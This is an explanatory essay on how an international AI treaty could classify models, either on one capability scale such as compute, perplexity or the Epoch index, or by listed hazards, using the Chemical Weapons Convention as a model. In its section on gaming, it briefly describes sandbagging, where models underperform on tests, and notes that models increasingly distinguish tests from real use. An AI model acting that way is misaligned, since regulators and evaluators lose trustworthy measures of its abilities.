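# Ranking AI models in a treaty: one general capability scale or separate listings by hazard

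## What are the two ways a treaty could classify AI models?

Researchers and campaign groups have drafted several international treaties on advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The drafters worry about a fairly small number of very capable systems that could help someone make a biological weapon, break into computer networks or escape human control. Each treaty therefore needs a rule for deciding which AI models carry obligations and which do not, possibly with several grades in between.

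A treaty could rank all models on a single scale of general ability and attach obligations to those in the upper part of it. Or it could list dangerous abilities separately, such as cyber attack, autonomous AI research or help with biological weapons, and attach obligations to any model that has one of them.

Both approaches have backers, sometimes inside the same company. Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, has proposed that all AI developers accept common limits based on "perplexity", a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, along with other measurements. This is close to a single ranking. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the proposal, according to Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*. But OpenAI's own safety policy, like those of its rivals Anthropic and Google DeepMind, treats each danger separately.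 *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that these policies require extra safeguards when a model reaches specific dangerous capabilities, rather than a certain level of general intelligence.

### What a treaty schedule does

A schedule is an annex to a treaty that lists the items to which particular obligations apply. The standard example is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has three schedules of chemicals. *Controlled Chemicals*, from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the agency that carries out the Convention, sets out how the duties differ between schedules. Schedule 1 lists chemicals with a history or high potential as weapons and few peaceful uses. A member country may produce no more than one tonne of them a year and hold no more than one tonne at any time, and it must also follow licensing rules and limits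 on transfers. Schedule 3 includes phosgene, which armies have used as a weapon and factories now use to make plastics. The requirements for Schedule 3 chemicals are lighter because they pose less risk and ordinary industry depends on them.

Each entry ties an item to a set of duties, commonly declaration, inspection, restricted transfer or prohibition. All four could plausibly apply to AI. A developer might have to notify an international agency before training a large model, or let outside testers examine it. Transfer rules might forbid the developer to publish the model or send it abroad. A prohibition would ban everyone from building such a model, either outright or until some condition is met.

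The analogy is imperfect because a chemical is the same substance in every laboratory and a chemist can identify it from a sample, whereas an AI model has no formula that an inspector could use to determine its abilities. The parties to an AI treaty would therefore first have to agree on how to measure models.

### How people describe and measure AI models

An AI model is a program that has learned from data how to turn inputs into outputs. What it learned is stored in its weights, which *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes as the numerical parameters that define how the model behaves. If a company keeps the weights on its own servers, it can monitor users, refuse some requests and withdraw the model. If it publishes the weights, the model is called open-weight. Anyone can then download it, run it and train it further, and nobody can recall the copies. A treaty duty that begins only after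 release would therefore come too late for an open-weight model.

"Frontier model" is the usual name for the most capable models of the day. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, use the term for particularly capable general-purpose AI, which can do many kinds of task, unlike narrow AI, which does one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines the frontier more exactly, as general-purpose models whose performance on a broad set of general tests is no more than a year behind the best. That definition works for deciding which companies to audit, but it would make an odd treaty threshold, since a model would drop out of the frontier as newer ones overtook it, even though its own abilities had not changed.

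A benchmark is a standard test with a fixed set of tasks and, usually, a numerical score, so that people can compare models. A capability evaluation is any systematic attempt to find out what a model can do, and may include benchmarks. In *Risk Tiers*, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) distinguish evaluations of broad skills that might carry over into dangerous fields, such as mathematics, from evaluations of one defined risk. Their example of the second kind measures how much better people become at synthesising a dangerous biological agent with the model than with an ordinary internet search. This difference is called uplift. A regulator can use a mathematics score to help gauge a model's general level and an uplift result to help assess one particular danger.

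All such results depend on elicitation, the effort that testers make to bring out the most a model can do. They may try different prompts, give the model software tools, or train it further on the task in question. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) note in *International Agreements on AI Safety* that changing the wording of prompts can alter a model's score significantly. Caputo and colleagues therefore treat evaluation results as lower bounds, since a model that scores poorly may have an ability that the testers did not find. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, which has made the problem worse.

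Training compute avoids some of this trouble. It is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations), and a developer can estimate it before the model exists. Models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, a regularity that researchers call scaling laws. But training compute is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the rule is meant to address. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, stress that it is a distant proxy because compute tracks capability imperfectly and capability tracks risk imperfectly, so the errors accumulate. They would not use a compute figure to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead. For such decisions they look to risk thresholds, which limit the risk itself, and capability thresholds, which set levels of ability at which an obligation begins.

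### The two schemes

A **general capability scale** is a single ranking of models by overall ability. The parties to a treaty choose a measure, score every model on it, set one or more thresholds, and decide what follows for models above each one. The measure could be perplexity or a composite of many benchmarks, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index compiled by the research organisation Epoch AI. Training compute measures an input rather than an ability, but it is often used in the same way. Scholefield and colleagues reviewed proposals for international agreements made since 2023 and found that most rely on a training-compute threshold. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) quotes a similar provision of the EU AI Act, under which a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train is presumed to have "high impact capabilities".

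A **hazard-specific listing** has a separate entry for each kind of dangerous capability. For each entry, the parties name the hazard, set a threshold for how much ability is too much, agree on a test for it and attach duties. The number of entries can grow quickly. One list that Scholefield and colleagues quote has nine, including cyber-offence, weapons acquisition, deception, political strategy and a model's ability to spread copies of itself.

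Each entry also needs its own evidence, which is more advanced for some hazards than for others. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) derives thresholds for three hazards. For cyber attack, it proposes a minimum threshold but leaves important quantities uncertain. For biological weapons, it lacks a key input, expert estimates of how much a model helps at each stage of the work. For automated AI research, it proposes a fairly simple rule based on how much the pace of AI progress increases.

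A general scale ranks all models in a single order, and models that tie carry the same duties. A hazard-specific listing gives each model a profile showing which thresholds it passes. If one model passes only the cyber threshold and another passes only the biological one, neither ranks above the other, and the parties do not need to decide which is more dangerous overall.

### Three invented models

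An invented example shows how the two schemes can classify the same models differently. The treaty in this example lists biological weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous AI research as hazards. Model A is strong at everything. Model B is as strong as A except in biology, because its developer filtered dangerous biology out of the training data. Model C is a small specialist biology model that matches A in the kind of biology that matters for weapons but is weak at everything else.

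| Model | General capability scale | Hazard-specific listing |
|---|---|---|
| A: strong at everything | Top tier | Biology, cyber attack and AI research |
| B: as strong as A, except in biology | Top tier, perhaps slightly below A | Cyber attack and AI research |
| C: small biology specialist | Bottom tier | Biology only |

A's classification would cause little dispute. The general scale puts B in the same tier as A, so if top-tier duties include precautions against biological misuse, B's developer must take them even though B lacks the relevant ability. C carries no duties on this scale, although it is as useful to a bioweapons programme as A. Listing by hazard classifies B and C correctly, provided the list includes the right hazards and the tests work.

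B and C are both plausible. Developers have tried filtering dangerous material out of training data, and specialist biology models such as ESM3 already exist. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) examines whether the EU AI Act covers ESM3. The Act's rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "significant generality", which it does not define, so it is unclear whether a model that performs many different tasks, all within biology, is general enough. Caputo and colleagues say that developers can reasonably predict the final abilities of most high-risk models from compute, data and architecture before training begins, but that specialisation in fields like biological research makes this harder.

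B's place in the table is also insecure, because someone could train B further on the missing biology, and if B is an open-weight model its developer could not stop them. A treaty with a biological entry would have to specify whether testers examine B as its developer released it or after a determined outsider has spent some money on further training. Whether B belongs in the same row as A depends on how much of the missing biology that outsider could recover, which is an empirical question.

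### Three tests for comparing the schemes

People usually compare the schemes on simplicity, resistance to gaming, and coverage of capabilities that nobody anticipated.

A classification is simpler when the parties have less to agree on and can check it more easily. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, make the case for compute largely on these grounds. Compute is a single quantity that a developer can easily calculate from the model's specifications or from records of hardware use. They argue that many other measures have several dimensions or, like capability benchmarks, go out of date quickly. Their argument supports a general scale only to the extent that the scale is based on compute. A scale built from benchmarks would also produce a single number, but the parties would have to agree on which benchmarks to include and how to weight them.

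Gaming means deliberately staying below a threshold while keeping the ability it is meant to control. Heim and Koessler consider compute fairly robust to gaming, because a developer who cuts compute will generally get a weaker model. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* is more doubtful. It argues that a given amount of compute does not fix a model's capability, so a compute threshold can encourage developers to work around it, and that compute figures are often proprietary or hard to verify. The disagreement is partly about time, since Heim and Koessler's argument assumes a fixed training method, while over several years developers find more efficient methods and reach the same ability with less compute. Heim and Koessler acknowledge this, so they discuss updating the thresholds.

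Capability tests can be gamed in another way. A developer that wants to stay under a threshold can put little effort into elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's full ability. The model itself may also perform below its real ability, which Bengio and colleagues call sandbagging. Commercial pressure has mostly pushed developers to inflate benchmark scores, so their past behavior is a poor guide to what they would do if a high score brought an inspection.

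Coverage of unanticipated capabilities matters because the list of dangers is incomplete. Caputo and colleagues expect fast-improving AI to bring "unknown unknown" risks, and Scholefield and colleagues consider it impossible to foresee every harmful scenario and every ability that might enable one. Some abilities emerge during training without developers predicting them. Suppose that models A and B both prove very good at manipulating financial markets, and that nobody thought to list this ability. Under a general scale, both models already carry top-tier duties. Under a hazard-specific listing, they carry only the duties from their other entries, which may or may not help with market manipulation, until the parties add a new entry.

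B and C are meant to measure whether a scheme sorts models correctly by well-known dangers, which these three tests do not directly measure.

### Duties are a separate choice

The choice between a general scale and a list of hazards does not determine how strict the regulation is. The Biden administration's Executive Order 14110 required developers to report to the government on models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. The Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation, a draft by Tolga Bilge, also uses training compute, but it would ban anyone from developing a model above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a quarter of the order's reporting threshold. Both figures come from the review by Scholefield and colleagues.

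Separate listings can also be strict or mild. The chemical schedules set a one-tonne ceiling for some entries and allow ordinary commercial production of others. In AI, the Global Call for AI Red Lines is a campaign for clear and verifiable limits on risks that its signatories consider unacceptable anywhere, which is about as strict as a listing can be. Companies' frontier safety frameworks allow for degrees of strictness. In these published policies, developers set capability thresholds and the safeguards each one triggers. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) gives pauses in deployment and appropriate levels of information security as examples of what crossing a threshold can require.

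The parties also have to decide who picks the safeguards. Caputo and colleagues describe one arrangement in which developers may choose any combination that reduces the risk to an acceptable level, and another in which a regulator prescribes safeguards for each tier regardless of cost. Either arrangement could be used with a general scale or with a listing.

A sorting error does more harm when the duties are stricter. If developers of top-tier models only have to file a report, putting B in that tier wastes a little of its developer's time, and overlooking C leaves an agency without one document. If top-tier models are banned, putting B there bans a useful model that could not have helped with a biological weapon, and overlooking C allows a model that could.

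## How does the Chemical Weapons Convention decide what to list?

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993, took effect in 1997 and has 193 members. It bans every chemical weapon, but its three Schedules list only the chemicals that governments must report and inspectors may check. To write the Schedules, negotiators had to compare substances that differ in toxicity, military history and commercial value. During the 1980s they used toxicity classes alongside lists.

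### What each Schedule requires

Member governments send the OPCW regular declarations about listed chemicals, and its inspectors visit the declared sites to check them. The Convention's Verification Annex sets the quantities at which these duties start. One member can also request a challenge inspection of another, according to the *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), a student briefing from the World Federation of United Nations Associations.

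| Group | Examples | What governments must declare | Other limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, VX, mustard gas, ricin | All production, except in research, medical and pharmaceutical laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year | One tonne per country; a few permitted purposes; transfers only to other members |
| Schedule 2 | Amiton, BZ and many precursors | Plants that handle more than 1 kilogram, 100 kilograms or 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical | No ceiling; no trade with non-members |
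| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide and common industrial precursors | Plants that make more than 30 tonnes a year | No ceiling; buyers outside the treaty must certify peaceful use |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | Ordinary industrial products | Plants that make more than 200 tonnes a year in total, or 30 tonnes of certain kinds | None |

A precursor is an ingredient used to make the final agent. For Schedules 2 and 3, the amount that triggers routine inspections is larger than the amount that triggers declarations. It is ten times as large for Schedule 2 and 200 tonnes for Schedule 3. Schedule 1 imposes more duties, and stricter ones. Costanzi and Koblentz (2020) explain in *Updating the CWC* that a government with a Schedule 1 production facility must describe it and its location to the OPCW, accept a prompt inspection and declare each year's planned work in advance.

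The Convention's Schedules sort chemicals into groups, and quantity thresholds determine which plants handling them must report. A plant that uses a small amount of a dangerous chemical and one that produces a large amount of a less dangerous chemical may both have to report.

### The guidelines for inclusion

The OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* opens with guidelines on what to consider for each Schedule, including past use and toxicity. A chemical that has been developed, produced, stockpiled or used as a weapon is a candidate for Schedule 1, and Schedule 3 has a similar test. The guidelines give no lethal dose, but their wording on toxicity weakens from one Schedule to the next. Schedule 1 is for toxicity that "would" enable use as a weapon, Schedule 2 for toxicity that "could", and Schedule 3 for toxicity that "might".

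A precursor can be listed because of its place in the production process. One used in the final step of making a Schedule 1 agent can go into Schedule 1 itself, while precursors from earlier steps usually go into lower schedules. OPCW's *Scheduled Chemicals under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)* chart shows this for mustard gas, tracing it back through a Schedule 2 precursor to a Schedule 3 one. Structural similarity also counts, but only for Schedule 1, where a chemical closely related to a listed agent and with comparable properties may qualify even if nobody has ever made a weapon from it.

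The last consideration is commercial use. Schedule 1 chemicals have little or no peaceful use. Industry does not make Schedule 2 chemicals in large commercial quantities, but it may do so with Schedule 3 chemicals. Under the guidelines, members take all these criteria "into account", but the guidelines do not set how much each one weighs. Each entry is a negotiated judgement, and two reasonable governments could apply the same guidelines and disagree.

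Many entries cover a family of chemicals by describing a common core and the range of parts that may attach to it. Every combination counts as listed. The nerve agents sarin and soman, for example, fall under a single entry. *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022) calculates in a footnote that one type of nerve agent has about 300 billion possible members, almost none of which anyone has made. Family entries make it harder to avoid the list by changing a molecule slightly. They can also cover harmless or useful products, so some have exemptions, such as the one for the insecticide fonofos in a broad Schedule 2 family.

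### Why toxicity alone does not set the Schedule

The United Nations' Globally Harmonized System (GHS), which standardises warning labels on chemicals, includes a general toxicity scale. It sorts substances into numbered categories by the dose that kills half of a group of test animals. For swallowed substances, Category 1 covers doses of up to 5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, and Category 5, the least toxic, extends to 5,000 milligrams. Inhaled substances have their own cut-offs. Anyone with the test results can place a chemical on this scale, regardless of who makes it or why.

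Phosgene is in GHS Category 1 for inhalation, as sarin is, and it caused most of the gas deaths in the First World War. But the Convention puts sarin in Schedule 1 and phosgene in Schedule 3, because plastics makers need phosgene in bulk and Schedule 1's one-tonne ceiling would shut them down. Hydrogen cyanide is in Schedule 3 for the same reason. The *Chemical weapons* page from the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will describes Schedule 3 as including "the least toxic substances", which is an easy mistake to make. The Schedule number reflects how dangerous a chemical would be as a weapon and how much it would cost the world to restrict it.

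The Schedules omit some highly toxic substances, including botulinum toxin, the most poisonous substance known, although they list two other natural toxins, ricin and saxitoxin, in Schedule 1. Using botulinum toxin as a weapon is still illegal under the Convention, and the Biological Weapons Convention covers it as well.

An AI treaty with hazard-specific entries could make the same kind of compromise. Its parties might put two equally dangerous abilities in different tiers because one is a by-product of skills that millions of people pay for. That would be defensible, but readers of the treaty would need to know that a lower tier did not mean less danger.

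### Toxicity classes in the negotiating drafts

*The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Bernauer, 1990), a guide written for the UN's disarmament research institute, describes the draft treaty as it stood in 1989. The draft's definition of chemical weapons named "super-toxic lethal", "other lethal" and "other harmful" chemicals. An annex set the toxicity values that separated these classes and described how to measure toxicity. It also held the lists of chemicals for verification, with guidelines for updating them. The draft thus used a rough toxicity scale to help define chemical weapons, and lists to determine what inspectors would look at.

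Some delegations also wanted to use the scale to balance the destruction of stockpiles. Countries would have ten years to destroy their stockpiles, and the negotiators wanted to make sure nobody gained an advantage partway through. They needed to compare one country's nerve agent with another's mustard gas. China proposed a formula based on weight and toxicity. Spain proposed calculating "quantities of equivalent risk" from the doses that kill or incapacitate half of those exposed. Belgium suggested that each country convert its lethal agents into equivalent weights of mustard gas and destroy a fixed share in every period.

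This was effectively a single scale, and it had problems early on. Belgium counted lethal chemicals separately from merely harmful ones because it was hard to set an equivalence between them. Mongolia objected that conversion factors would be complicated to apply, and preferred to put weapons of similar effect into categories and count mass within each. The question was still open when Bernauer finished his book. The final Convention is closer to Mongolia's idea. It divides stockpiles into categories, beginning with weapons based on Schedule 1 chemicals, and counts unweighted tonnes.

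The final definition also dropped the toxicity classes. It covers any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm through its action on living processes. The treaty did keep the lists, and a later working paper of the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva body that negotiated it, describes the rules for verifying industry as "basically agreed" for chemicals in Schedules 1, 2 and 3 and their related facilities.

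The negotiators' reasons for giving the lists this role have to be inferred. A toxicity class has no fixed membership, so a company would have to test each of its products to learn whether it had to report, whereas with a list it knows in advance. Toxicity also doesn't indicate whether a chemical has peaceful uses, which heavily affects the reporting burden on industry. The main consideration was probably that verification needs a rule plant managers can apply routinely. Kelle notes that even with the lists, officials without training in chemistry may struggle to compare a molecule with a family entry, though a chemist can do so fairly easily.

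A chemical's lethal dose is a physical quantity that laboratories can measure in roughly the same way. The convention's negotiators still could not agree to use it as a common unit, even for the narrow purpose of setting the pace of destruction. The parties to an AI treaty would not have such a quantity to start from. To adopt a single measure of AI ability, they would have to agree on what it measures as well as on how to use it.

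### Two provisions that work beside the lists

The *Annex on Chemicals* states that the Schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". The definition is in Article II of the Convention, and lawyers call its central rule the **general purpose criterion**. Under this rule, every toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a purpose that the Convention permits, such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical attack, and its type and quantity fit that purpose. A factory may hold a few cylinders of a toxic gas for its own process, but it would have to justify holding enough to fill artillery shells.

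Intentions are hard to prove, but the second condition lets inspectors compare a stockpile with what a declared activity would plausibly need. It also covers chemicals invented after the negotiators wrote it, so it serves as a catch-all clause. I discuss later whether an AI treaty could have an equivalent.

Unlike the Schedules, the general purpose criterion gives little warning, because it does not specify which activities a government must report. The Convention partly makes up for this by requiring declarations for plants that officials call "other chemical production facilities", which make unscheduled organic chemicals. A plant reports because of its output, even if it has never made a listed chemical.

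CBW Events, which reports on chemical and biological weapons diplomacy, describes a tension between these declarations and the Schedules. The negotiators arranged the lists around the most toxic chemicals, which they saw as the greatest risk. But many of the other plants could make scheduled chemicals with little or no adaptation. A modern, flexible plant that makes nothing on any list may be more useful for making a weapon than an old plant that makes a Schedule 3 chemical all year.

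The rule for these plants resembles a general capability scale more than a hazard-specific listing. It uses annual tonnage as a proxy for what a plant could do, just as training compute can stand in for what a model can do. Tonnage is a crude measure, but companies already know the figure. Plants covered by the rule only have to be declared and may be inspected. The Convention's prohibitions rest on the general purpose criterion, and its strictest controls apply to Schedule 1 chemicals.

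### Chlorine in Syria

Chlorine was the first gas that armies used on a large scale in the First World War, yet it is not listed in any Schedule. It meets at least two of the Schedule 3 guidelines, since it has been used as a weapon and industry makes it in large quantities. The negotiators left it out, most likely because water treatment plants and chemical plants everywhere depend on it. The rule for unlisted organic chemicals does not cover the plants that make chlorine, because it is not organic.

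Syria joined the Convention in October 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and gave up its declared stockpile. Reports of chlorine attacks began the following spring. In 2016 a joint investigation by the OPCW and the United Nations concluded that government forces had dropped chlorine on Talmenes in April 2014 and on Sarmin in March 2015. OPCW investigators later reached a similar conclusion about Douma, where an attack in April 2018 killed 43 people. Syria denied responsibility.

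Using chlorine to kill people is illegal under the general purpose criterion, so the absence of chlorine from the lists gave Syria no defence. The UN Security Council condemned the use of chlorine as a weapon in 2015. But the Convention provided no early warning, because Syria had no duty to declare its chlorine and inspectors had no routine reason to ask about it.

Listing chlorine might not have helped much. Every country has large amounts of it for ordinary uses, and a declaration of the total would not have shown that a few cylinders had gone to an air base. Listing also did not stop the use of sarin, a Schedule 1 chemical that the joint investigation found Syria had used at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. Lists work best on chemicals whose mere presence is suspicious. When a dangerous item is widespread, a treaty depends on rules about its use and on investigations afterwards.

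### The nerve agents added after Salisbury

The Schedules did not change until 2020. An attack in Salisbury, England, led to the first amendment. On 4 March 2018, someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian agent who had defected to Britain, and his daughter with a Novichok, one of a class of nerve agents that Soviet scientists had developed in secret during the Cold War. Britain accused Russia, which denied involvement. On 30 June, a discarded perfume bottle exposed Dawn Sturgess and her partner to the same agent in nearby Amesbury, and Sturgess died.

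The agent was not on the lists. Costanzi and Koblentz write that Western governments had known of the Novichoks by the 1990s but did not try to include them in the treaty, because they feared revealing their intelligence sources and did not want to advertise a new class of nerve agent to people who might copy it. Any public list risks this kind of advertising, because it shows everyone what the drafters consider worth worrying about. A hazard-specific listing for AI would reveal less if it named broad abilities and the test questions stayed secret.

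Changing a Schedule is simpler than changing the rest of the treaty. A member proposes a change, the OPCW's director-general evaluates it, and the Executive Council, a smaller body of member states, makes a recommendation. The recommendation becomes final unless a member objects within 90 days, in which case it goes to the yearly conference of all members.

In this case there were two proposals:

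- Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed two large Novichok families in October 2018. Kelle dates the proposal to 16 October, Costanzi and Koblentz to 25 October.
- Russia answered on 30 November with five groups of its own. Two of them overlapped with the first proposal, and one covered carbamates, a different class that the United States had studied as possible weapons during the Cold War.

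The Council recommended the joint proposal on 14 January 2019 and rejected the Russian package on 25 February. The OPCW's staff had found that one of the five groups of chemicals in the Russian package did not meet the Schedule 1 guidelines, so the guidelines had some effect even though they contain no numbers or weights. Russia then objected to the joint proposal, which sent both proposals to the conference. Russia dropped the disputed group in September, and the conference adopted both proposals by consensus on 27 November 2019.

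The OPCW's consolidated text (2019) gives 7 June 2020, 27 months after the attack, as the date the change entered into force, though Kelle gives 20 June. The change took effect later for Canada, one of its sponsors, on 5 February 2021, according to the Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2021).

The new entries were probably easy to agree on because an attack had focused attention on the problem and the chemicals had almost no commercial value. Australia's regulator consulted industry and found no past or present interest in making or using them, according to *Amendment of the Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Regulations 1997*, a notice from the country's foreign ministry (DFAT). A proposal to list an AI ability that companies were selling would meet far more resistance.

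The delay also gave governments time to dismantle Novichok facilities they wanted to hide, since they do not have to declare any they dismantled before the amendment took effect in June 2020. Costanzi and Koblentz point out that in April 2018, a month after Britain's accusation, Russia announced it would demolish the institute at Shikhany where former Soviet scientists say the agents originated. If the demolition finished by June 2020, Russia would have nothing there to declare.

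In August 2020, about ten weeks after the new list took effect, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned with a nerve agent that, according to the OPCW's analysis, was not in any Schedule. Kelle reports that the agent's structure combined features of two of the new entries. One of those entries covers a single chemical instead of a family, and Costanzi and Koblentz had recommended widening it in April 2020 because it would not cover variants. Kelle concludes that no list, however long and sophisticated, will ever be complete.

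His conclusion is right, but the amendment still achieved something. Countries now have to declare work on the listed agents, and the OPCW has added reference data on some of them to the database that its inspectors and partner laboratories use to identify chemicals. The poisonings were all already illegal under the general purpose criterion, but no one was held to account under it in the Navalny case. In October 2021 Britain and 44 other members formally put questions to Russia, which replied with a long set of documents that did not answer them. More members repeated the request that November, but none had asked for a challenge inspection by the time Kelle wrote.

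### AI-designed chemicals

In March 2026, a temporary working group of the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board published *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), based on a year's work by 15 specialists. The group estimates that the known chemical warfare agents have thousands of potential relatives that may be similarly lethal but fall outside current controls. Software that searches through possible molecules could find them faster than chemists working by hand.

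The listing of precursors has a similar weakness. Some AI tools work backwards from a target molecule to suggest ways of making it, and the group warns that they could find routes that use only unscheduled ingredients. Someone who followed one of these routes might never buy anything that triggers a declaration. Remote laboratories make this worse because a customer can order an experiment without touching the chemicals, so monitoring purchases of materials and equipment misses some of the activity.

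The group recommends that the OPCW explore using the same tools defensively, to map the chemicals around known agents, predict their toxicity and detectability, and look for synthesis routes that avoid scheduled chemicals. This could shorten delays like the one after Salisbury, because the OPCW would already know something about a new agent when it appeared. But a published map would also help poisoners, and the same dilemma kept the Novichoks off the original lists.

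None of the report's sixteen recommendations would change the Schedules or the general purpose criterion. That is reasonable for the chemicals, since a poison is equally illegal as a weapon whether software or a chemist designed it. But the group acknowledges that the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI, so it proposes contact with developers, a list of warning signs and training for governments. A rule about the models themselves would have to come from outside the OPCW.

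### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Quantity matters much less for models than for chemicals. The Convention's reporting rules depend on quantity because a tonne of a Schedule 1 agent in a warehouse poses a very different risk from 100 grams in a hospital laboratory. A model's weights are a file, and anyone with one copy can easily make more. An AI treaty could still exempt small developers or small experiments, but it could not assume that someone with only a few copies of a model posed little risk.

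An expert can also learn a good deal about a chemical from its structure before anyone makes it, which is how a family entry can cover billions of molecules that exist only on paper. Experts cannot learn anything comparable from a model's weights, so membership of an AI entry would have to depend mainly on tests of behaviour.

The most serious difference is that a chemical's properties are fixed, while a model can gain abilities through fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of material) or through access to new tools such as a search engine, a code interpreter or an automated laboratory. The OPCW's working group describes how researchers changed the parameters of a commercial drug-discovery model, which then generated tens of thousands of molecules with very high predicted toxicity, some of them related to known warfare agents. Predicting toxicity is far from making a weapon, but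 a regulator who had assessed the model as its developer normally used it could easily have classified it as a harmless aid to medicine.

The Schedules' treatment of precursors is a partial answer. A chemical one production step away from a nerve agent can be in Schedule 1 even though it is not the finished weapon. A treaty could similarly classify each model by what it can do after a modest amount of further training. Model B in the earlier example would then count as a biological hazard if that much training could restore the missing biology.

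The difficulty is deciding what counts as one step. Chemists know which reactions lead to sarin, and those reactions do not get easier simply because a new product has come on the market. But improving a model becomes less expensive as training methods improve, and new tools can add to its abilities without changing its weights. A model that tested below a threshold in January might belong above it by December. Inspectors for an AI treaty would therefore have to keep testing the same models, whereas OPCW laboratories do not have to reassess sarin every year.

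## What would a single scale measure?

A general capability scale needs a quantity that ranks models as the lethal dose ranks poisons. Researchers have constructed several, and three are serious candidates for a treaty. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one index. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, estimates how long a task a model can complete. The third is perplexity, which developers track while training a model and which OpenAI proposed in November 2026 as the basis for industry-wide limits. Between 2023 and 2025, OpenAI's models rose steeply on the first two scales but barely moved on perplexity.

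### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark makes a poor treaty scale because strong models soon answer almost everything correctly, and models that took different tests can't be compared directly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems by placing models and benchmarks on the same scale. The method resembles item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies it to a growing set of results, covering 41 benchmarks according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

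Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula at the centre of the index:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how sharply scores rise as capability passes that difficulty. If C equals D, the expected score is 50%. A more capable model should score higher, and the curve flattens near 0% and 100%.

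A benchmark's slope determines how sharply its scores rise with ECI. Epoch estimates a difficulty of 145.4 for both WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI a slope of 0.21. A model with an ECI of 150 should therefore score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI separates models well near its difficulty level but hardly at all far from it.

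Epoch has only the scores, so it estimates every C, D and α at once by finding the values that best reproduce them. Suppose one model took an easy test and a medium one, while another took the medium test and a hard one. Because both took the medium test, the fit can place both models and all three tests on one scale. Ho and colleagues did this with 179 models, 38 benchmarks and 1,324 scores, which cover about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

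The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would leave the formula's predicted scores unchanged. Epoch sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and measures other models against them. An ECI of 150 does not mean 15% more ability than 130, just as 30 °C is not twice as hot as 15 °C. Other models' values also shift slightly when Epoch adds data. OpenAI's o1 has 142.3 in one Epoch table and 142.7 in a later one. A treaty that used the index would have to name an edition or define its threshold by a reference model, such as "as capable as GPT-5".

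Epoch's current method is Bayesian and produces a spread of plausible values for each model. Epoch publishes the average, along with an interval that should contain the true value nine times in ten. Gemini 2.5 Pro has an ECI of 144.6 (interval 142.6 to 147.3), and OpenAI's o3 has 147.1 (145.3 to 148.5). If a treaty set a threshold at 146, o3 would be above it and Gemini 2.5 Pro below, but an inspector could not be confident about either. The parties would need a rule for these cases, such as using the upper end of the interval when the duty is light and the average when it is heavy.

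Epoch scores a model only if it has at least four results between 10% and 90%. That is sensible for an index of leading models, since a result near 0% or 100% gives little information. But Model C, the small biology specialist, would probably have no ECI at all. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index* says that its coverage of smaller models is patchier because it gives priority to frontier models. A treaty body would have to run the tests itself instead of relying on public results. It would need to do that anyway, because developers can choose which scores to publish and can train towards well-known benchmarks, as Epoch AI's *FAQ* notes.

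### How much one number leaves out

The formula gives each model a single C, as if ability were one thing. Ho and colleagues write that this is "of course not the case" and that they chose it for simplicity. They found that the formula accounted for about 81% of the variation in scores, on average, for benchmarks with more than 40 results, and about 71% for those with more than 25. Epoch AI has also compared rankings on individual benchmarks with rankings on the index, and found a median correlation of 0.90, although the lowest was 0.46. Some of that agreement is automatic, because the index is built from those benchmarks.

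The errors follow a pattern. Anthropic's Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a software-repair benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Ho and colleagues consider this weak evidence that the two companies train for different things. Whatever the cause, two models with the same ECI can differ in ways that a regulator would care about but that the index alone doesn't show.

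The choice of benchmarks also determines which abilities count as "general", so governments would be deciding that when they negotiated which tests to include. If a treaty body added ten biology benchmarks to the 41, Model B, whose developer filtered out dangerous biology, might drop a few points even though the model hadn't changed. Nobody sets the weights by hand, but a steep and consistent benchmark affects the result more than a shallow and noisy one.

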